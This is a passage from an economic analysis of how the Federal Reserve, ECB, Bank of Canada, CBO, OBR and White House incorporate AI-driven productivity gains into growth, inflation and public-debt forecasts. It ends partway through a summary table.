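In June officials expected unemployment to stay at 4.2% to 4.3% through 2028 while GDP grew by 2.2% or 2.3% a year. Steady unemployment usually means that the economy is growing about as fast as its potential, so the median official probably thinks potential output is growing at a little over 2.2% a year now and will slow to 2.0% later. A one-time gain spread over several years would produce this path, and the task-based formula implies that kind of gain. An investment boom that ends would produce the same path, so we can't tell the two apart from these projections.

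The minutes of each Federal Reserve policy meeting describe the staff forecast in words. In December 2025 the staff raised their forecast of GDP growth through 2028, partly because they expected potential output to grow faster, according to a summary by Coinlive, a news site. A month later they still expected GDP to outgrow potential and forecast higher inflation as a result, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. In June 2026 they forecast that GDP would grow in line with potential that year and slightly faster over the following two years. They cited persistently strong productivity growth and further gains in AI-related investment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

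So the staff baseline includes strong productivity growth and counts AI as a source of spending, but the minutes don't attribute the productivity growth to AI. They do show that the staff expect demand to grow at least as fast as supply, so the extra spending from data centres, rising share prices and the rest of the economy at least matches whatever AI adds to supply in their forecast.

The committee was divided in June. Some officials thought AI investment would probably raise the growth of productivity and potential output in the coming years, though they were unsure when and by how much, and they expected the boost to demand to come first. Most thought growth above potential could make inflation more persistent. The minutes use words such as "some" and "most" and don't give counts.

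Fed governor Lisa Cook, who has spoken about AI more often than most of her colleagues, said in February 2026 that the Fed was already incorporating AI into its forecasts, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Her examples were the effect of data-centre investment on growth and the possible effect on the neutral interest rate, not estimates of output per hour. In a speech that month, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), she argued that AI could speed up the creation of ideas, a channel the task-based formula leaves out. She also warned that in a productivity boom a rise in unemployment might not mean the economy had more slack, but she thought it was too early to make out the details.

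By September she was more specific. In Cook (2026), *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*, she expected productivity gains to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", meaning somewhat slower price rises, though too late to offset the inflationary pressure building in 2026 (quoted in Irwin (2026), *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). Three days later she told an audience at the New York Fed that she worried about when those gains would come, according to Saphir (2026), *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*. Her expectation of modest disinflation is the nearest thing to an AI forecast from a Fed official in 2026, but it is a forecast of inflation, and she didn't give a model for deriving productivity growth from it.

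Warsh had earlier endorsed the idea that AI would raise productivity fast enough to allow stronger growth with less pressure on prices. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August, he asked instead whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and if so, when. Irwin reported that he also called AI "potentially a new factor of production", alongside labour and capital. Forecasters currently divide AI between capital and TFP. To treat it as a separate factor, they would need to estimate its share of national income and its growth rate, and there is no long history from which to estimate either.

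When the Fed raised interest rates in September, its chairman called productivity growth strong but gave no figure (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). Warsh has also set up a task force on what AI means for Fed policy, due to make recommendations by the end of 2026. Its three members all have ties to companies that build or finance AI. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist, Asha Sharma is a Microsoft executive, and Charles Jones, whose work on research bottlenecks was discussed earlier, is a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. Their recommendations could lead the Fed to publish an explicit assumption about AI and productivity, though it is not required to.

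### The European Central Bank

In March 2026 the ECB's chief economist presented ECB staff scenarios for the next ten years (Lane 2026, *AI and the euro area economy*). If firms and workers adopt AI quickly, it adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the euro area. If adoption is as slow as it was for earlier general-purpose technologies, it adds about 0.2 points.

The staff used three inputs: the speed of adoption, the share of GDP made up of tasks exposed to AI, and the cost saving in those tasks. This is close to Acemoglu's method, except that adoption replaces his "share worth automating". Halving the share of firms that adopt AI therefore halves the gain. The spread within the fast scenario comes from the exposed share. If nothing else differs, raising the gain from 0.3 to 0.4 points requires an exposed share about a third larger.

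Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, gave the same range for fast adoption at a conference in Paris on 4 December 2026, nine months and several generations of AI models after Lane's speech. He put the gain from slower adoption at roughly half that, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity growth*. The ECB (2026) published the speech as *The AI opportunity for the euro area and the ECB*.

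Lane was explicit that the figures in the December speech are for TFP, though news coverage called them productivity gains, which readers could take to mean output per hour. Over ten years, the fast scenario raises TFP by 3% to 4% and the slow one by 2%. Using the conversion from the first section, output per hour would be about 4.5% to 6% higher in the fast scenario and 3% higher in the slow one, once firms have invested to match.

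That conversion may overstate the gain for Europe. Much of the capital behind AI sits in American data centres, and European firms rent it. Lane pointed out that payments from the euro area to owners of intellectual property located in the United States had grown fivefold in a decade. He read this as a sign that countries can gain from technology without investing as much as the country that develops it. But the fees count as imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP, so part of the gain goes abroad.

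#### Which scenario is Europe in?

The worker data point to fast adoption. In the ECB's survey of consumers, 26% of employees used AI at work in 2024 and 40% did in 2025. Vujčić said that more than half did by December 2026. The internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach 40%.

Two-thirds of the 5,000 firms the ECB surveyed, and almost 90% of those with at least 250 staff, reported that their employees used AI, but only 7% reported using it significantly. Lane considered the low figure important because earlier technologies raised productivity mostly when firms reorganised around them, which most European firms have not done with AI. Firms that use little or no AI cited a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatible systems. Lane added obstacles that no single firm can remove, such as Europe's many small businesses, its thin markets for risky investment and, in some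 countries, the slow movement of workers between jobs.

The 7% is probably the better guide for forecasting. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user in the consumer survey, but the cost savings in the formula require whole tasks to become cheaper. The fast scenario should become the central one only if the firm survey shows much deeper use.

Vujčić also said that the typical user saves around three hours a week, which can be used to check the scale of the estimates. Three hours is about 8% of a 36-hour week. If half of all workers save that much, the saving is about 4% of all hours worked. Labour makes up about two-thirds of costs, so the TFP gain should be nearly 3%. On these figures, a gain close to what the fast scenario allows for the entire decade has already happened.

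The economy-wide data don't show such gains. In November 2025 the ECB's president, Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, described the aggregate effect as "still barely visible in the data", and in March Lane called it limited and uncertain. Users may overestimate the time they save, or spend it checking the AI's work or doing things that don't add to measured output. If most of the reported time savings don't raise output for these reasons, even the slow scenario will require firms to change how they use AI, because more users alone won't be enough.

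Both scenarios also leave out the gains from faster research, which Lane thought could be the largest. He expected the debate about AI's long-run effect to continue for decades and focused on the shorter run.

### The Bank of Canada

The Bank of Canada has gone furthest in putting AI into its baseline forecast. Each April its staff estimate how fast potential output will grow around the world, and the Bank uses these estimates in its main policy report. The 2026 estimates are in *Assessing global potential output growth* (de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues, 2026). Staff papers don't necessarily express the Bank's official view, but these estimates were key inputs to its April forecast.

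For the United States, the staff started from Acemoglu's four-input formula and replaced his values with larger ones:

- For the exposed share, they used a 2023 IMF working paper by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues that separates tasks in which AI can replace the worker from tasks in which it assists the worker. They counted all of the first kind and half of the second.
- For the share worth automating and the cost saving, they took the midpoints of the ranges in Aghion and Bunel.
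- They adjusted the labour share in their own model using information from Acemoglu.

De Munnik and colleagues estimate that AI will add about 0.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth for ten years, or roughly 4% in total. They name their sources but don't print the values they used, so the share of tasks exposed to AI has to be inferred from the result. With Aghion and Bunel's main values for the other three inputs (0.50, 0.40 and 0.57), a 4% gain requires an exposed share of about 0.35, which lies between Acemoglu's 0.20 and Aghion and Bunel's 0.60. This figure is rough, because the midpoints of the ranges may differ from the main values.

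Counting half of the tasks in which AI assists the worker is a rule of thumb. It matters because, in the trials described in the previous section, AI mostly helped people with work they went on doing, and the rule halves that category.

#### Data centres count before anyone uses them

The staff added a second AI effect for the United States, on top of the 0.4 points. Large technology firms are investing heavily in 2026 and 2027, which raises capital per hour and therefore potential output.

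The staff estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting wear, so a data centre raises estimated potential output as soon as it is built, even if it turns out not to be useful. If it sits half empty, GDP falls short of what the capital should have produced, which appears as weak TFP growth. An investment boom can therefore make a forecast of potential output look right for a year or two before there is evidence on whether AI is useful. De Munnik and colleagues list a rapid fall in AI investment, if returns disappoint, among the risks to their estimates.

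#### Region by region

For other economies, the staff scaled the US figure using outside comparisons of how well countries develop and spread AI, including an index from the consultancy Capital Economics. This method gives the largest gain to the United States, followed by China, then other advanced economies, then emerging markets. Such indexes are good at ranking countries, but a ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the second country will gain 90% or 50% as much as the first, so the staff had to judge the size of the gaps themselves.

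The table gives their projections of potential output growth. The third column compares them with the previous year's assessment, averaged over 2026 to 2028.

| Region | Growth in 2026 and 2029 | Change since 2025 assessment | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3%, 2.4% | +0.1 pp | About 0.4 pp on TFP, plus AI investment |
| Euro area | 1.2%, 1.2% | +0.2 pp | 0.2 pp on TFP; main reason for the revision |
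| China | 4.3%, 4.1% | +0.2 pp | Main reason for the revision |
| Japan | 0.6%, 0.7% | None | Larger boost, cancelled by weaker labour data |
| Oil-importing emerging economies | 4.1%, 4.2% | +0.1 pp | Raises productivity growth, along with economic reforms |
| Rest of the world, including Canada, Britain and Australia | 2.3%, 2.1% | +0.2 pp | Raises productivity growth |
| World | 3.1%, 3.1% | +0.2 pp | Largest reason for the revision |

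The United States has the smallest revision of the three largest economies, even though it has the largest AI effect, because lower immigration, an ageing population and tariffs counteract that effect. The staff expect tariffs alone to leave potential output 0.2% lower by 2029, because they raise the price of inputs and shield inefficient firms from competition. Without the 0.4 percentage points from AI, US potential output would grow by at most 2.0% a year in 2029.

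That equals the Fed's longer-run median, but the match doesn't show that Fed officials assume no productivity gains from AI. The Fed's longer-run projection has no set date, and its officials may expect slower growth in hours than the Bank of Canada's staff do.

Bank of Canada staff estimated the gain for the euro area at 0.2 percentage points, which they noted matched the ECB's slow-adoption scenario. The Bank has in effect treated that scenario as likelier than the ECB's fast-adoption one. If it had used the fast scenario, its projection for euro area potential growth would be 1.3% or 1.4% a year instead of 1.2%.

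In the Japanese row, projected productivity growth is higher than in the 2025 assessment because of AI, but projected growth in hours is lower by about as much. The projection for total growth is therefore unchanged, which hides both revisions.

#### Canada

In May 2026, in her first speech as a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, Michelle Alexopoulos said the Bank was already including "limited gains" from AI in its projections and its estimates of potential output (Insurance Journal, *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country’s Ailing Productivity*, 2026). About 12% of Canadian firms were using AI in 2025. The Bank had called the country's weak productivity an emergency in 2024.

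De Munnik and colleagues give no separate figure for Canada, but they report that their ranking of regions agrees with a companion estimate for the Canadian economy. That ranking puts advanced economies below both China and the United States, so the Canadian figure should be under 0.4 points, and "limited" seems a fair description of it.

### Why the estimates sit in the lower half

Central bankers have a very wide range of estimates to choose from. Lane's list ran from Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years to a June 2023 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which put the combined effect of AI and other automation at up to 3.4 points of productivity growth a year through 2040. Measured as TFP, the main task-based estimates range from 0.07 to about 0.9 points a year, and the central banks' figures all fall below the middle of that range.

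Geography is part of the explanation, because the higher estimates are mostly for the United States, whose economy is more exposed to AI. Bergeaud's estimate for the euro area is about 0.3 points, so the ECB's fast scenario is at or above it and the slow one is somewhat below. The ECB therefore isn't especially cautious compared with estimates for its own region. The American estimates are more comparable to the Bank of Canada's figure of 0.4 for the United States, which is close to the middle of the OECD's 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6.

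Central bank staff haven't run new trials of AI at work. They have taken inputs from published papers, and the Bank of Canada's staff used midpoints when the papers disagreed. The midpoint between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.37 percentage points a year, almost exactly the Bank of Canada's own estimate. A bank that wants a defensible estimate will tend to choose one near the midpoint, since it can cite both sides. But averaging two estimates built on the same formula doesn't correct for what the formula omits, such as faster research and the cost of reorganising firms.

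Central banks also set interest rates with the next two or three years in mind, a shorter period than the estimates cover. Suppose a bank assumes that AI adds 0.4 points a year and the true figure is 0.7. After three years, its estimate of potential output is too low by about 0.9%. That is enough to matter for interest rates, but it is no larger than the usual uncertainty about the output gap. After ten years the error is 3%, which would be serious for a budget office but is largely outside a central bank's horizon. If the gains come late, as the history of electricity suggests, the error in the first three years is even smaller.

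If a central bank overestimates the productivity gains from AI, it will keep interest rates too low and let inflation rise, while if it underestimates them, it will keep rates too high and the economy will lose some output and jobs. Fed officials probably fear the first mistake more, because US inflation was 3.4% in August 2026 and had been above their 2% target for more than five and a half years. A low assumption about AI protects them against that mistake.

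Cautious estimates like these will tend to be too low if AI keeps improving, because their inputs are out of date before a bank uses them. The Bank of Canada's 2026 estimate relies on papers from 2023 and 2024, which describe AI systems several generations old. In 2025 its staff included only a modest gain from AI, and only for major advanced economies. A year later they raised the estimate and extended it to every region, citing better AI and wider use. They list faster adoption, a wider range of affected tasks and falling costs as reasons it could rise again. The estimate could also fall if adoption stalls or if AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers, which is one of the formula's inputs. If that share fell from 0.57 to 0.50, a gain of 0.4 points would shrink to 0.35.

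| Bank and economy | Where AI appears | Number | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, United States | Staff baseline, minutes and speeches | None published. Longer-run GDP growth went from 1.8% to 2.0% in March 2026, with no reason given | "Within the next few years" (Cook, on disinflation) | Not published |
| ECB, euro area | Scenarios | 0.3–0.4 pp a year on TFP with fast adoption, about 0.2 pp with slow | Ten years | Adoption × exposed share of GDP × cost saving |
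| Bank of Canada, United States | Baseline | About 0.4 pp a year on TFP, plus AI investment | Ten years | Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs |
| Bank of Canada, euro area | Baseline | 0.2 pp a year on TFP | Projection to 2029 | US figure scaled by country comparisons |
| Bank of Canada, Canada | Baseline | "Limited gains"; by implication under 0.4 pp a year | Not stated in the speech | Separate staff estimate |

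## What budget offices and finance ministries assume

Budget offices forecast further ahead than central banks, ten years in the United States and fifty in Britain, so a small assumption about AI can add up to a large sum of money. The US Congressional Budget Office adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI, and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility adds 0.2 points by about 2031. The White House assumes economic growth of 3.0% a year in its budget, which would be hard to reach without a far bigger contribution from AI than either office expects.

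### The Congressional Budget Office

The CBO's first report on AI gave no estimate. The House Budget Committee, which commissioned it, described the analysis as qualitative and highlighted a passage comparing AI with the steam engine and electrification. In February 2026 the CBO included an estimate of AI's effect in its baseline for the first time. It projected that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It also projected that output in 2036 would be 1% higher than without AI, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*.

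The CBO's figure is close to Acemoglu's estimate of a 1.16% gain in GDP over ten years. But Acemoglu estimates the whole gain from AI, while the CBO adds only the gain beyond the ordinary progress already in its historical average.

Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes the CBO as basing its estimate on AI applications "currently in production". The CBO expects these to make businesses more efficient and better organised, but only gradually, because firms take years to build such tools into their work. On that wording, the estimate covers AI that firms could already buy when the CBO closed its economic forecast in December 2025, not the newer models released in the year since.

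The CBO said 0.1 points could be too low, because AI might speed up the invention of new products and new tasks for workers. It also said AI might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades, in which case the right addition would be close to zero because the historical average already includes that pace.

#### Why the forecast slows as AI spreads

The CBO expects productivity growth to fall over the decade, though one might expect it to rise if AI's effects build up gradually. Productivity here means potential output per member of the labour force, which differs slightly from output per hour. The figures below come from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), the CBO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March.

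| Period | Growth in potential output | Growth in labour force | Growth in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1974–1981 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 1982–1990 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 1991–2001 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 2008–2025 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2026–2030 (projected) | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 2031–2036 (projected) | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

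AI's addition, which averages 0.1 points, can't offset a slowdown of 0.2 points between the two projected periods, even if most of the addition arrives late. The slowdown has to come from other parts of the forecast, likely including investment. Swagel told the senators that business investment would grow by 3.9% in 2026, driven by spending on generative AI and by tax incentives in the 2025 reconciliation act, and would then slow. Data centres built in 2026 raise capital per worker early in the decade. AI therefore affects the CBO's forecast through capital as well as through the 0.1 points, as in the Bank of Canada's forecast, and the capital effect may be larger in the first few years.

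The CBO's forecast of GDP growth after 2026 has barely changed since January 2025, even though its view of AI has, because it has also cut its labour force forecast, as the labour force column shows. It now expects the US population to grow by 0.3% a year on average, half the rate it projected a year earlier, which means 2.4 million fewer people of working age by 2035. In its January 2026 forecast, the CBO (2026) listed AI's effect on productivity among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, and lower immigration and the fading stimulus from the reconciliation act among those holding it back.

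#### How uncertain it is, and what has changed since

In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO estimates a roughly two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, compared with 0.1 points for CBO's AI assumption.

The CBO could soon raise its AI figure. Swagel said at a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis conference in October 2026 that the CBO had detected faster TFP growth, and that its forecast due in early 2027 would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth as a result. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone can steady the debt*, reported the remarks but no new number, so 0.1 points remains the latest published assumption.

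### The White House's 3%

The administration expects real GDP to grow by 3.0% a year, against the CBO's average of 1.8% for 2027 to 2036. That difference would make the American economy about 12% larger in 2036 than the CBO projects. The Treasury, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Council of Economic Advisers write the administration's forecast together.

If the labour force grows at 0.4% a year, as the CBO projects, output per worker would have to grow by 2.6% a year for the economy to grow by 3.0%. That is faster than in any period in the table above, including the post-war boom. If the labour force instead grew at 0.7%, its rate from 2008 to 2025, output per worker would have to grow by 2.3%. That is still faster than in the 1990s, and the administration's immigration policy makes the larger labour force less likely.

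If AI supplied the whole difference, it would have to add 1.3 points a year, the CBO's 0.1 plus the missing 1.2. That equals the top of the OECD's 2025 range for the United States and is a little below Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, which Briggs and Kodnani expected only after wide adoption. The White House path would then need a gain at the upper end of the published estimates, starting almost at once. Tax cuts and other policies could supply part of the difference, so the forecast requires at most 1.3 points from AI.

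The administration does rely on AI in its public arguments. Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that productivity gains from AI were central to its case for lower interest rates, and that the CBO's figure weakened that case. Bove reported that in January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers compared AI-related investment with railway building during the Industrial Revolution, and credited AI-related investment with 1.3% of GDP growth in 2025, a figure that reflects spending rather than output per hour.

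Growth in 2026, the first year of the 3% path, appears to be falling short. The White House budget office forecast 3.2% for the year, while the Federal Reserve expected 2.3% and the CBO 2.2%, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter, and Ma reported in October that even bullish Wall Street forecasts for the full year were only 2.5%. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had forecast 5% for 2027. When the economist Menzie Chinn plotted the data in August, GDP was following the average forecast from the Wall Street Journal's April survey of economists (Chinn (2026), in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*). One year is weak evidence about a ten-year average, but if growth falls nearly a point short in the first year,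 it will have to be faster in later years to average 3%.

The White House's central forecast of 3.0% real growth, combined with 2% inflation, means nominal growth of about 5%. That is just inside the upper edge of the range that the CBO expects to contain actual growth with two-thirds probability, which implies roughly a one-in-six chance that growth will be at least as high as the White House forecasts.

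### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's forecast has moved in the opposite direction from the White House's. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of trend productivity growth, which now rose gradually from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% by 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The October 2026 forecast extends the rise to 1.1% in 2031, including the 0.2 points from AI.

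If AI contributes almost nothing in 2026, it accounts for about half of the 0.4-point rise in trend growth in output per hour between 2026 and 2031. Without AI, that growth would be only 0.9% in 2031.

The paper the OBR published with its November 2025 forecast put AI's possible lift much higher, at up to 0.8 percentage points on annual growth within ten years, with most of it in the second half of that period. A five-year budget forecast ends about when the larger gains would start, so the OBR can be fairly optimistic about AI in the 2030s and still include only 0.2 points in the figures the Chancellor has to work with.

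The OBR estimates that half a point of productivity growth is worth £40–50 billion of annual borrowing by 2030–31, which implies that 0.2 points in every year would be worth £16–20 billion. But AI's contribution reaches 0.2 points only towards the end of the forecast. If it averages half that over the period, the government has in effect already counted on roughly £8–10 billion a year from AI.

The OBR's addition for Britain is twice the CBO's for the United States, even though the task-based studies put America's gain at least as high as Britain's. Differences in method explain some of the gap. The CBO counts only the part of AI's gain that exceeds normal technical progress. The OBR made its addition to a forecast that it had just cut after years of weak growth, so that forecast already included less normal progress.

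#### From a decade to half a century

The OBR assumes that AI's contribution to TFP growth continues permanently after the five-year forecast, as part of the rise in TFP growth from 0.8% to 1.0% a year. Acemoglu's formula instead gives a one-time gain in productivity.

The difference becomes large over 50 years. If AI accounts for half of the rise in TFP growth, or 0.1 points, output per hour grows 0.15 points a year faster as capital catches up, and is about 7% higher after 45 years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a smaller effect, in which AI leaves US GDP 1.5% higher in 2035, almost 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075 than it would otherwise be. In that model, growth returns almost to its earlier trend once firms have finished adopting AI. It stays 0.04 points a year higher because the industries that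 benefit most from AI were already growing faster than the others.

Which treatment is better depends on whether AI speeds up research, an effect the task-based estimates leave out. A permanent rise in TFP growth makes sense if AI keeps producing new ideas. If AI mostly makes existing office work cheaper, the OBR's long-run figure should fall back in the 2040s or so.

### What faster productivity does to public debt

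The OBR's July 2026 report contains the largest published estimate of productivity's effect on debt. If TFP grows by 1.3% a year instead of 1.0%, government debt in 2075–76 is about 120% of GDP lower than in the baseline, and its unsustainable rise starts nearly 20 years later. Almost all of this effect depends on one assumption about spending.

#### Why spending decides the result

The extra 0.3 points of annual TFP growth add about 0.45 points to annual growth in output per hour, which makes the economy roughly 22% larger after 45 years than it would otherwise be. Tax receipts stay near 41% of GDP. The OBR assumes that public sector pay, government investment and welfare payments rise with the faster growth, and that all other spending stays constant in real terms.

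A service that costs £100 in an economy of £1,000 takes up 10% of GDP. If the economy grows by 22% and the service still costs £100, its share falls to 8.2%. When this happens to a large part of the budget every year for decades, the government borrows less and pays less interest, so debt falls.

The OBR also tried the alternative, in which total spending before interest takes the same share of GDP as it would have without the faster growth. Debt is then only slightly lower than in the baseline. Receipts and spending both rise with the economy, so the gap between them stays the same share of GDP. The slight fall in debt comes mainly from old debt becoming smaller relative to a larger economy.

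The second version assumes a constant spending share, which the OBR notes fits the broad trend of the past 50 years. Voters in a richer country tend to want better hospitals and schools, and the government has to raise the pay of nurses and teachers or they will leave for private firms. A finance minister who expects AI to reduce the debt is therefore also assuming that future governments will turn down most of that demand.

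For the public finances, the sector in which productivity rises may matter more than the size of the rise. In the OBR's baseline, health spending rises from 8% of GDP in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76, partly because the OBR assumes that productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. In a scenario without that extra cost pressure, for example because technology makes the health service more productive, health spending reaches only about 9% of GDP, and the projected rise in total spending is around three-fifths smaller. An AI system that let hospitals treat more patients with the same staff could do more to hold down British debt than a larger productivity gain in banking or law, because the state pays for hospitals directly.

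The downside risks are larger. With TFP growth of 0.2%, debt rises almost two and a half times as fast as in the baseline. Keeping debt from exceeding its 2030–31 level of 95% of GDP would take an immediate and permanent tightening of more than 8% of GDP, against 3.8% in the baseline. If a government waited until the early 2050s to see how productivity turned out, it would need to tighten by about 8% of GDP instead of 3.8%, even in the baseline.

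#### How much growth would steady American debt

The same question about spending is part of an argument in Washington. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". A few weeks later, Swagel estimated that it would take real growth of 5–6%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 3.5–4% a year for a decade. Ma reported all three figures.

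A short formula explains most of the disagreement. Let d be debt as a share of GDP, p the primary deficit (the deficit before interest) as a share of GDP, i the average interest rate on the debt and g the growth of nominal GDP. Then, approximately:

$$\text{change in } d = p + (i - g) \cdot d$$

Debt stays stable as a share of GDP when nominal growth equals the interest rate plus the primary deficit divided by the debt. American debt is about 100% of GDP, and the CBO projects a primary deficit of 2.1–2.6% of GDP, so nominal growth has to exceed the interest rate by a little over two points. Swagel assumed interest rates of 4–5% and calculated that nominal growth would have to be 7–8%, or 5–6% after inflation. He warned that he was doing the sums on the spot, and the formula gives slightly less. The government's average interest rate is lower than he assumed, because it issued much of its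 debt when rates were low. The CBO's figures imply an average of about 3.2% now and 3.8% in 2036. At those rates, the formula gives required growth of 3.5–4.1% after inflation, almost exactly Penn Wharton's range.

Bessent's 3% growth could pass this test if Congress spent no more dollars than the CBO now projects. The economy in 2036 would be 12% larger than the CBO expects, so spending before interest would be about 17.7% of GDP instead of 19.9%, roughly equal to revenue. That would eliminate the primary deficit, and debt would fall as a share of GDP. If spending instead rose in line with the economy, the primary deficit would remain at about 2% of GDP and debt would keep rising relative to GDP.

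Swagel gave two reasons to doubt that version. Faster growth raises wages, which in turn raises Social Security pensions, and it tends to push up interest rates. The CBO's projected rates are already above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects faster productivity growth. Swagel estimated that each additional percentage point on the debt-to-GDP ratio also raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 percentage points. The projected climb from 101% to 120% of GDP would add nearly 0.3 percentage points, or about $160 billion a year on $56 trillion of debt once the government has refinanced all of it.

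AI's contribution is small beside that. One per cent more output in 2036 would raise about $83 billion in extra revenue that year, at the CBO's figure for tax as a share of output. *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, accepts that strong growth is needed, but only as part of a remedy for the debt.

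#### Pricing a tenth of a point

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that each 0.1 points of annual labour productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his paper. That is plausible, because if the extra growth starts in 2027, tax revenue rises by about $400 billion, and higher pensions and interest rates offset part of that. It also fits the CBO's rules of thumb. In April the CBO (2026) estimated that four scenarios with slightly worse economic conditions would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits for 2027 to 2036. Baseline deficits total $24.4 trillion, so the CBO's entire AI assumption is worth a little over 1% of projected borrowing.

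Luck warns that borrowing could be up to $2.2 trillion higher if the recent strength in US productivity is an after-effect of the pandemic, when firms kept more staff than they needed. Huxiu blames the CBO for counting AI gains that haven't arrived. But at $300 billion for each 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth, $2.2 trillion implies an error of about 0.7 points a year, seven times what the CBO added for AI. Most of that risk therefore lies in the rest of the productivity forecast and would exist without AI.

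Estimates of the possible saving vary just as widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's very preliminary estimate is that AI will cut deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports a much higher estimate, which is coincidentally also $2.2 trillion. Saving that much over a ten-year budget period would take around 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate for TFP. The economists Bove cites expect other effects to offset some of the saving. The government would pay pensions for longer if AI helps people live longer, a shrinking labour force would pay less tax, and an AI arms race would raise government spending.

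### When income moves from wages to profits

All these sums assume that the government collects the usual share of any extra income. It may collect less, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. The OBR lists this among the risks to the higher-productivity scenario, since a larger part of GDP might go to profits if faster growth came partly from AI.

The CBO's projections for 2026 show how much US federal revenue depends on the split of income between wages and profits. Wages and salaries are 42.0% of GDP, and payroll taxes, which fund pensions and health care for the elderly, raise 5.7% of GDP, or 13.6% of wages. Domestic corporate profits are 11.1% of GDP, and the corporate income tax raises 1.3% of GDP, or 11.7% of profits. Most wage earners also pay individual income tax. If two-thirds of that tax falls on wages, it takes roughly another 14% of them, bringing the total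 to about 27%.

Now let AI raise output by 1%, as the CBO expects by 2036. There are several ways to divide the gain:

- If wages and profits keep their shares, revenue rises by about 0.175% of GDP.
- If the whole gain goes to profits and wages don't change in dollar terms, revenue rises by about 0.12% of GDP, a third less.
- If wages also lose ground, so that 1% of GDP moves from wages to profits, the government loses about 0.16% of GDP, which cancels nearly all of the gain in the first case.

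These are average tax rates, and the government would recover some of the loss when shareholders paid tax on dividends and capital gains. Even so, a one-point fall in the wage share is enough to remove almost all of the budget's gain from ten years of AI growth. The economy would still gain, but most of the gain would go to shareholders.

The CBO's baseline assumes no shift of income towards capital. It projects wages at 42.1% of GDP in the 2030s, a little higher than today, and a fall in profits from 11.1% to 10.0%. The 0.1 points it adds for AI therefore bring in revenue at the normal rate or slightly better. If the CBO raises its AI assumption in early 2027 and leaves the wage share alone, its deficit forecast will improve by more than if it also assumed that AI moved income towards capital.

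In Britain, income tax and National Insurance, a tax on earnings that pays for state benefits, raise about 18.5% of GDP, while corporation tax outside the oil and gas sector raises a little under 4%. If labour receives two-thirds of national income, as the OBR's weights imply, these taxes take about 28% of labour income and 11% of other income. This overstates the gap somewhat, because pensioners and landlords also pay income tax. A shift of five points of GDP from wages to profits would reduce revenue by about 0.8% of GDP a year. If that loss lasted from 2031 to 2076, it would add around 37% of GDP to debt before interest, nearly a third of the reduction in debt under the higher-productivity scenario.

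The same productivity gains from AI can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes the OBR describes. Faster growth lowers debt a great deal if governments restrain spending, hardly at all if they don't, and could worsen the public finances if wages also fall far enough relative to profits. A finance ministry can't tell from a productivity forecast alone which outcome to expect.

The table lists the official assumptions, with the Penn Wharton Budget Model for comparison.

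| Body | AI's contribution | Total growth assumed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, United States | About 0.1 pp a year; output 1% higher by 2036 | GDP 1.8% a year, 2027–2036 | Baseline, February 2026; update due early 2027 |
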